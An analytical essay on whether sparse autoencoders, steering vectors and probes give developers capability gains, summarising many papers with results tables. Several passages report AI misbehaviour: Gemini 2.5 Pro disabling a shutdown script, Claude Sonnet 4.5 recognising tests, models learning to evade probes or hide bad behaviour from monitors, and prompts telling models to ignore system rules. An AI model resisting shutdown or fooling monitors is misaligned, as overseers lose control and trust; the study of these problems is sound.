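Suppose two classes lie four standard deviations apart along the best direction, with equal noise in every direction. A linear probe that finds this direction has an AUC of Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An SAE feature pointing 60 degrees away captures half the separation, and its AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. Adding SAE features to the probe helps, but each one also increases the risk of overfitting.

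Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several possible problems mattered most. Harmful intent may be a loose human category that no small set of concepts captures. The concept may instead be simple, but the SAE may have failed to learn its parts cleanly. Irrelevant patterns in the data may also have features, in which case a sparse probe is no more likely to use the right ones.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment does not test how accurately SAEs describe a model's internals. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because that prediction also assumes that classifiers are more robust when they use few concepts. I think this is a fair defence of SAEs as science, but it doesn't give a company a reason to choose an SAE-based classifier. Marks also argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier is ordinary machine learning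 and should count as a baseline from outside interpretability. On that view, losing access to all SAE research would not put a competitor at a disadvantage on this task.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about an unexplained behaviour, but said they perform worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. For example, SAEs helped researchers discover that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

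SAEs can also expose faults in a dataset. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They fixed the formatting before running their main comparison, so the linear probe got its near-perfect score on a dataset that an SAE had helped correct.

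Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faults this way. In a set of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels. But the team also found both faults with an ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the texts where it responded most strongly or its predictions differed from the labels. The SAE was still more convenient, because public websites already list descriptions of its features.

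Simpler methods have also worked in other cases where researchers used SAEs. Researchers used SAEs to uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, but searching the training data by meaning later proved to be a good alternative. By switching off gender-related SAE features, Marks and others stopped a classifier from relying on gender to predict people's professions. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

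*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to compare language models. The SAE takes in a numerical description of each word in context and the probabilities that different models gave that word. Its features pick out narrow kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. A developer could use these features to find where a rival's model is ahead, and would need only that model's output probabilities, not its activations.

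### Choosing and generating training data

Knowing which features a dataset activates could also help a developer decide what to train on. *Diversity-driven data selection for language model tuning through sparse autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of a set of training instructions with SAE features and uses that measure to select examples. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) does something similar for images, scoring each one by the common and rare features it contains. Developers can already measure variety with ordinary text or image embeddings, so SAE methods need to outperform those.

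The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the fullest account from a leading developer, presents SAEs as tools for building models. Alibaba released SAEs for seven Qwen models with the paper. Alibaba Cloud says they were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, an eightieth of what OpenAI used to train its SAE for GPT-4, so many companies could use the same method.

The Qwen Team's main data experiment tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones:

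1. They ran existing safety examples through the SAE and listed the safety-related features that none of the examples activated. A language model judged which features were relevant.
2. They generated new requests and answers from written descriptions of the missing features.
3. They kept only the examples that did activate the intended feature.

The table shows the effect of adding different safety data to the same general training set. Safety accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

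| Safety data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 79.00 |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 73.71 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% | 74.45 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 guided by features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 77.03 |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 82.56 |

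With 8,000 examples, the feature-guided mixture came within a point of the safety accuracy achieved with 120,000. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The model answered harmful requests four points more often than it did after training on random synthetic data, but that difference could easily be chance, since the rates move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind. Customers value a model that refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement counts as a capability gain even though the project was about safety.

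The matched budget makes this comparison fairer than most. The results show that filling gaps works better than generating safety examples at random, but they don't show that finding the gaps requires an SAE. A language model could also list neglected topics in detail, and that would be a harder baseline to beat.

The Qwen Team also tried to fix a fault in which a model switches language mid-answer. They found the features for each language and penalised excess activity in them during fine-tuning. The results below are for switches into Chinese and Korean, with the larger of two training sets.

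| Model and language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best alternative without SAEs | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The SAE method did better in every comparison, but for Chinese its lead almost disappeared in the larger model. A language is also a known concept with plenty of labelled text. Researchers could find a direction for Chinese without an SAE by subtracting a model's average activations on other text from its average activations on Chinese text. Testing the SAE method against that direction would show whether the SAE was needed.

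The team also used SAE features to reduce endless repetition, another rare fault. They used the features to make a model repeat itself during reinforcement learning, so that training could penalize the repetition. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The team had first tried using features to produce better answers for the model to imitate, which would have been more useful to a developer trying to make a model more capable. That approach failed because steering could not supply correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

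*Qwen-Scope* also describes a way to reduce testing. The team recorded which features each benchmark activates and found that 63 per cent of those for GSM8K also appear for MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, so a developer that runs MATH may be able to skip GSM8K. Across 17 benchmarks, a redundancy score based on features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with one based on actual model results. The benefit is modest but real if the result holds up, because developers test many versions of a model during training. The evidence for the team's toxicity classifier is less persuasive. The classifier had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, above 0.90 on English text, but the team gives no score for a linear probe, the method that beat SAEs in the earlier tests.

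### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

After the harmful-intent experiment, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025 it had also dropped near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

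The team thinks it would have seen the weakness of SAEs sooner if it had tested them on tasks in 2024 instead of working to lower their reconstruction error. The team had unusual advantages, including its own SAEs, plenty of compute and access to a leading model's internals, so a competitor working from the published papers would probably do no better on the same tasks. The methods the team now tries first, such as prompting and linear probes, are also old and widely known, so a rival learns little from hearing that they work.

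But its judgement was about safety, and it says it was under no pressure to be useful to Google. The new strategy could increase leakage, since research aimed at measurable results on current models is easier for other developers to apply. Some researchers also reject the change. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and cites progress on simpler, more faithful circuits. If that programme succeeds, the record of SAEs will be a poor guide to how much the programme's results could help a competitor.

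### From weak safety tools to weak capability tools

For classification, sparse autoencoders will probably disappoint developers as they have disappointed safety researchers. Most of the 113 tasks had nothing to do with safety (one was to identify whether an athlete played basketball), so a company building a topic filter should expect the same result as one building a deception monitor.

The inference is much weaker for model development, because errors do less harm there than in monitoring. A monitor that misses one kind of deception may fail in the case that matters most. A developer looking for better training data can try a suggestion from an SAE on a small model and drop it if the scores don't improve, so a bad suggestion wastes only one experiment. An SAE that misses many of a model's concepts could still be useful this way. Poor reconstruction hardly matters either, because the finished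 model contains no SAE.

Developers who can test ideas at low cost can also get ideas from less expensive methods than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They can group failures by topic with embeddings, or ask a strong language model to read thousands of bad answers and describe what they share. Whenever researchers compared SAEs with a carefully built alternative, most of the SAEs' advantage shrank or disappeared. The Qwen results are the best evidence that SAEs do have an advantage, but they cover narrow faults in fairly small models and don't include the most demanding baselines.

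Developers have nevertheless begun to use SAEs for purposes unrelated to safety. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is an independent developer's set of SAEs for all 64 layers of an Alibaba model, trained on 110 million tokens of code per layer. It is meant for choosing which features to feed to a draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large one can check them together and generate text faster. The natural baseline is the same draft model fed ordinary activations, and any gain would be easy to measure in tokens per second.

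## Steering as a way to improve or customise models

Nanda concluded that simple methods beat SAEs at both detecting and controlling a concept once researchers know which concept they want. The simple method for control is a steering vector, which anyone can make without an SAE. A company that wants more formal replies or shorter reasoning already knows what to look for, so steering is the interpretability technique closest to a product feature. It competes with two established methods, writing the request into the prompt and fine-tuning the model on examples.

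### Making a steering vector

Steering replaces an activation x with x + av, and the usual recipe for v has three steps:

1. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average each set.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a company wanted formal replies. Two formal emails give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two casual ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new activation of (2, 1) measures 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along v, close to the casual average of 2.8. Adding 5v moves it to (5, 5), which measures 7.0, close to the formal average of 7.8.

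Adding 20v would move the activation to (14, 17), which has length 22. That is nearly three times the formal average, and the later layers have never processed anything like it. Strong steering therefore tends to produce text that is full of the concept but rambling or irrelevant.

A moderate push can also have side effects. If the formal emails were longer than the casual ones, v would partly encode length, and steering for formality would also make the replies longer. For some concepts, adding the vector even produces less of the intended behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work that calls these concepts "anti-steerable".

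### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of steering with alternative methods. It tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from public lists of SAE features. Each concept had 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that did not. The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, five to choose the best steering strength and five to score the steering.

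A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer marked 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores 0 overall.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
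| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (the recipe above) | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.098 |

Increasing the strength of any steering method made the model's answers to the instruction worse. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while most of the vectors improved little or got worse. The linear probes ranked near the bottom at steering, even though they were among the best at detecting the same concepts. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept does not always make the model express it.

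Later work has partly rehabilitated SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them, and nearly tripled the SAE score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select features and came close to LoRA, which was itself well behind prompting.

### Catching up with the prompt

Later methods train the vector more carefully or vary it from token to token. The table shows AxBench scores at layer 20 of each model.

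| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of answers so that adding the vector makes the answer with the concept more likely than the ordinary one, and removing that direction does the reverse. RePS still trailed prompting on larger models, scoring 1.269 against 1.547 on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a vector from a written description of the concept. FLAS, from *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), replaces the single addition of a vector with several small learned steps.

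A-PSR imitates prompting directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method learns the strength from the activation itself:

x′ = x + a·ReLU(w·x + b)·v.

The method applies this at every layer, and training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations match those that a successful prompt produces. The best steering method of this type is therefore, in effect, a compressed version of the prompting baseline.

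These scores overstate the progress, because AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and poor fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusal. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and the prompt raised it by 0.96, but A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.48 points and the prompt by only 0.11. Prompting also kept its whole benefit when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while A-PSR kept 92 per cent, the simple difference in means 46 per cent and FLAS 43 per cent.

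Steering does seem to offer something extra in two situations, one of which is when it is added to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 per cent of them with a prompt alone and 93.1 per cent when a single-layer version of their method was added, with almost no loss of coherence. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent but lost about two points of coherence. A company whose software depends on correctly formatted output would value this improvement.

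Steering can also help keep a model away from a concept when users push for it. The RePS paper tested models on 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), with user messages telling the model to ignore them. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a written rule scored 0.275 at best, while a RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models did worse with written rules, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Without an attack, however, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering on every model.

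### Steering a base model to reason

Changing a model's style is a smaller gain than making it better at mathematics. Developers train a base model further to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model instead.

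They trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they used, on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's working. The features corresponded to types of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The two models then worked together:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system outputs it.
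2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation and identifies the type of step.
3. The system adds the matching vector to the base model's activation, and the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closes. For Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model scored 61.1 per cent, the steered model 81.8 and the reasoning model 95.8. Steering therefore closed 20.7 of the 34.7 points, or about 60 per cent of the gap.

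The average was roughly 76 per cent across four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. The system steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in these pairs. The directions of the trained vectors mattered, because when the researchers replaced them with random vectors in two pairs, the models did worse than with no steering.

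The average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the small models raise it. On the two harder benchmarks, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered about half the gap. Recovery was far lower when the reasoning model had learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for this group, which matches their results only if the group includes one model with mixed training. The four pairs whose reasoning model learned only by imitation average about 8 per cent.

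None of this lets a competitor skip reasoning training. The system has to run the finished reasoning model at every token to find the disagreements and choose the vectors, and training the vectors also requires that model's predictions. A competitor who can do this already has the better model, and would score lower by running both models than by running the reasoning model alone.

The finding could still be useful to developers. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a more efficient training method might teach the same thing. Venhoff and colleagues mention this possible use but have not developed such a method.

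### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. Every extra token costs the developer money, so a steering vector that shortens the reasoning without reducing accuracy is a capability gain.

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided models' reasoning into three kinds of thought: execution, which advances the solution; reflection, which checks it; and transition, which tries another approach. They sorted thoughts by keywords such as "Alternatively". To compute the steering vector, they measured activations at the line breaks between thoughts and subtracted the average for reflection and transition from the average for execution. SEAL adds this vector at each such line break as the model reasons.

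The baseline lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which requires no knowledge of activations. The table shows accuracy and average tokens per problem on MATH500.

| Model | Unmodified | Word penalty | SEAL | Tokens saved by SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 | 21% |
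| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4%, 2,113 | 89.4%, 1,966 | 91.0%, 1,716 | 19% |

The smallest model's accuracy rose by a striking 11 points, but the word penalty achieved most of that gain. The largest model gained almost no accuracy, and it lost about a point on the hardest problems. The token savings are more robust. A vector made from mathematics problems also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's programming score from 44.5 to 51.7 per cent and cut its token use by 13 per cent.

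Chen and colleagues did not compare SEAL with simply asking for brevity. *SEER* (2025) tested a prompt requesting reasoning "as concisely as possible". The prompt shortened the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by more than half on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and accuracy stayed level or rose for several models. Other models' reasoning shrank much less. The two papers used different tests, so they don't show which method is better, but a prompt can shorten reasoning by 20 to 30 per cent on at least some models.

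A developer can also train a model to be brief, and steering can help produce the training data. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) builds a vector from pairs of wordy and concise solutions and reports shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy. *S3-CoT* (2026) uses a similar direction to make a model write short solutions, which then become training examples. Shortening solutions is easier than supplying correct multi-step reasoning, which the Qwen Team's steering failed to do, because the model can already solve the problem and only has to write less. The trained model no longer needs the vector, so customers would see only a cheaper model.

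### Persona vectors and cleaner fine-tuning

Runjin Chen was the first author of both *SEAL* and Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The method needs only a written description of the trait. A language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The target model answers questions under both kinds of instructions, and a judge discards answers that didn't follow them. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

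Developers can subtract a persona vector while a model runs or, more unusually, use one during fine-tuning. Training data may teach a model bad traits along with useful skills. In preventative steering, engineers add the vector for a bad trait throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the steered model already shows the trait, fine-tuning does less to build it into the parameters.

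Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers written to be malicious. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 91.7 for "evil" after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. With milder data, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. They also found that the added vector often reverses the training signal along the trait's direction, so training pushes the model away from the trait.

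Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning what it is supposed to learn. In another test, every malicious training answer was in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model was meant to pick up. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99 per cent of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 51 per cent after preventative steering. Stronger steering blocked the malicious trait almost completely but also blocked the capitals. This would be a drawback for a business that fine-tunes a model to learn its house style.

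Prompting is again a close alternative to steering. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction such as "be evil" in the training examples and leaves it out after training. It reduced the score on the malicious data to 31.6 and harmed the capitals by a similar amount. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) notes that traits can still occasionally appear. Steering was clearly better at removing a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues continued training a malicious model on malicious data, steering lowered the score by 61 points relative to undefended training, while inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered it by less than one point.

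In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also checked general ability. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised the trait's expression to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table shows how much expression remained at the strongest steering setting they tried, and the range of MMLU scores across all settings.

| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | MMLU |
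|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points for a given model and trait, so the method had little effect on general knowledge. The traits mostly persisted, however, and the success rate of harmful requests changed more than they did. On the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, steering against hallucination had the unintended benefit of cutting that rate from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, but steering against sycophancy in Llama raised it slightly, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run. A company selling fine-tuning could offer preventative steering as protection against messy data, but it would have to test each trait and model separately.

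### Steering as a product

Anthropic briefly offered Golden Gate Claude to the public in May 2024. It showed that a company could steer a commercial model and that people enjoyed it. It also had a drawback, because the model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, which few customers would want. Goodfire then built a more practical tool for developers, called Auto Steer. The user types a description such as "be funny", and the tool writes contrasting examples, finds the SAE features that separate them, and returns a short list of features to change, with the amount to change each one.

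*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the description to the prompt, using 14 descriptions and 171 MMLU questions. The results for Llama-3.3-70B follow, with behaviour and coherence scored out of 5.

| Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
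| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the model's manner more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. Accuracy was lowest when the requested tone was motivational, with only 36.3 per cent of answers correct. Auto Steer relies on SAE features, which ranked low on AxBench, so newer methods might reduce accuracy less. Still, a customer who wants a friendlier medical or legal assistant can't accept that many extra errors.

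Prompting also works through any text interface, and the customer can read and edit the instruction without searching for the right layer and steering strength. Steering's main practical advantage is that its vectors are small. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a vector in 16-bit precision takes 8 kilobytes, so a provider could store one for every customer. Serving thousands of separately fine-tuned models is harder, because the provider has to keep swapping their adapters.

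Developers can also use steering where an instruction might backfire. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model often recognised the tests. Telling it that it wasn't being tested might have made it more suspicious. According to Nanda, the company instead subtracted a vector made from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. He says the model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test.

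All of these uses require access to activations, so a customer using Claude or GPT through a text interface cannot steer it unless the provider adds a control. A rival developer can steer its own models or open-weight ones without the original vectors. *VERS* (2026) tests ways to transfer a steering vector from one model to another, but a rival can easily make its own vectors, since AxBench built each of its vectors from only 144 examples.

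## Probes in training, debugging and commercial products

A linear probe uses activations that the model has already computed. Applying it to a vector of 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads and evaluates the text. A judge with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion operations per token, about 2 million times as many as the probe.

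Developers already use probes, which are small classifiers, to watch for misuse. Probes can also score a model's answers during training, and related tools can help engineers find out why training went wrong. These two uses matter more for capability leakage than misuse monitoring does, because they are more likely to improve the model.

### Watching for misuse

Google runs probes on the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. The saving is smaller than the 2 million-fold saving from a linear probe, partly because these probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. If the network's first layer had 100 outputs, that layer alone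 would need 100 times as many operations as a linear probe, which would reduce the ratio to 20,000.

The team also changed how a probe combines its scores, because simple probes fail on long prompts. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose someone hides a 100-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the probe scores each attack token +10 and every other token −1. The average is −0.999, so the attack goes undetected. The team's chosen design averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which here is +10.

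The table compares that design with a standard linear probe and three Gemini models used as judges. In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Missed known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
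| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| Standard linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The selected probe was about as accurate overall as the two stronger judges. It caught more of the known jailbreaks than any judge, but it missed 42 per cent of the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, compared with 21 per cent for Flash.

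Combining the two kinds of classifier worked best, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. When Flash handled about 8 per cent of requests, the error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. A similar combination could also outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

The savings could be large for a competitor. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. If answering requests costs 100 units and monitoring them all costs another 100, sending only 8 per cent to the monitoring model reduces the total from 200 to about 108. They present the paper as a case study for other frontier developers, so they openly intend it to be useful to rivals.

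Research on low-compute monitoring already passes between competing companies. Kramár and colleagues built on two studies by Anthropic researchers and tested a probe design from one of the studies. The design, which smooths the probe's scores along the text, had an overall error of 8.63 per cent, largely because it raised false alarms on long prompts.

This is a capability gain only for a developer that would otherwise have paid for a judge to monitor its users. Linear probes have been public since 2016, so the paper's contribution is the improvement over them, which cuts overall error from 6.18 to 2.64 per cent.

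### Rewarding a model with its own activations

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's attempts. A program can score code by running it, but no simple program can check every claim in an essay. A language-model judge with web search can, but it is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that judging with probes.

The team works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. It started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight chat model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the factual claims in the model's answers and checked them with web searches. It also graded the model's attempts to repair false claims. The team used these labels to train four probes, which work as follows:

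1. A localisation probe marks each factual claim in an answer.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the estimate is high, the system asks the model in a separate exchange to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe scores the response. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

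After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, and another 13 came from retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58 per cent figure also depends on using the probes to choose among 32 candidate responses to each suspect claim.

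Much of the improvement did not require the new training. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent when the probes monitored it and its corrections were inserted into the text. A competitor that copied only the training step and ran the model without probes would get the 10 per cent reduction.

The system still left many errors. The probes caught 56 of every 100 false claims that the trained model made. The model corrected about 12 of those and retracted about 20, but it handled the other 24 badly. About 15 per cent of the claims that the probes flagged were not false.

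The training seems to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. Of ten standard benchmarks, MMLU fell the most, from 69.2 to 67.2. Without corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The saving is limited partly because a 12-billion-parameter model still has to process every attempt to produce the activations. The $3,818 covers only the rewards, not the earlier use of Gemini to label the probes' training data.

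A cheaper reward is not useful if it produces a worse model. The team compared the probes with another inexpensive method, asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 attempts to choose from, selecting by probe gave successful repairs nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its ratings did not reflect.

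But that comparison used the untrained model. It would be more informative to train one copy of Gemma on probe rewards and another on Gemini's verdicts, then count the false claims each makes. If training on Gemini's verdicts produced a much better model, a leading developer could easily afford $344,064. The saving matters more to a small company, or to a large one that wants to train for far longer or reward many behaviours at once.

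Even so, this is one of the more direct capability gains from interpretability, because customers value a model that invents fewer facts, the method depends on reading activations, and any developer can repeat it on its own model. The main uncertainty is whether it works on models much larger than 12 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues also want to use probe rewards to shorten code and reasoning without harming performance, which would make a model cheaper to run.

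### Training a model to fool the probe

The main objection to this kind of training is that the model may learn to evade the probe. Suppose the reward for a claim is σ(w·x), where x is the activation of the model being trained. A false claim with w·x = −2 earns a reward of 0.12. Training could raise the reward by making the model write a true claim instead, or by changing the parameters so that the same false claim produces w·x = +2. The second change would raise the reward to 0.88, but the model would still make the false claim and the probe would no longer detect it.

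Goodfire responds by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text that the model in training writes. Because the copy's parameters never change, the same words always get the same probe score, and the model in training can raise its score only by writing something different. It might still find odd phrases that produce misleadingly high scores, which is one reason the reward also depends on clarity and relevance.

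The results support this reply so far. By Gemini's grading, the model repaired more of its false claims as training went on, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to score well on the probes. The reward probes also selected equally good repairs whether they were applied to the frozen copy or the trained model. But Gemini had supplied the probes' training labels as well, so a systematic error shared by Gemini and the probes could have gone unnoticed, although the team checked many labels by hand. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might eventually produce evasion.

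People worry about this partly because OpenAI found that training against a monitor could teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath take the danger seriously and say their techniques are immature and developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

Training against a probe is more dangerous for safety work than for ordinary product development. After training against a hallucination probe, a developer can fact-check a sample of the model's claims and discard the model if it still makes too many mistakes. A developer that trains against a deception probe may have no comparable check, and could lose its best means of detecting deception. Safety teams therefore have a strong reason to wait, but a competitor who only wants a more accurate chatbot has much less reason to do so.

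### Tracing a fault to its cause

Developers can use a probe reward to change a model's behaviour without learning what caused it. In debugging, they look for the cause, which could be a batch of training examples, a badly designed reward or a misleading instruction. If they find it, they can remove it instead of training a second behaviour on top of the first.

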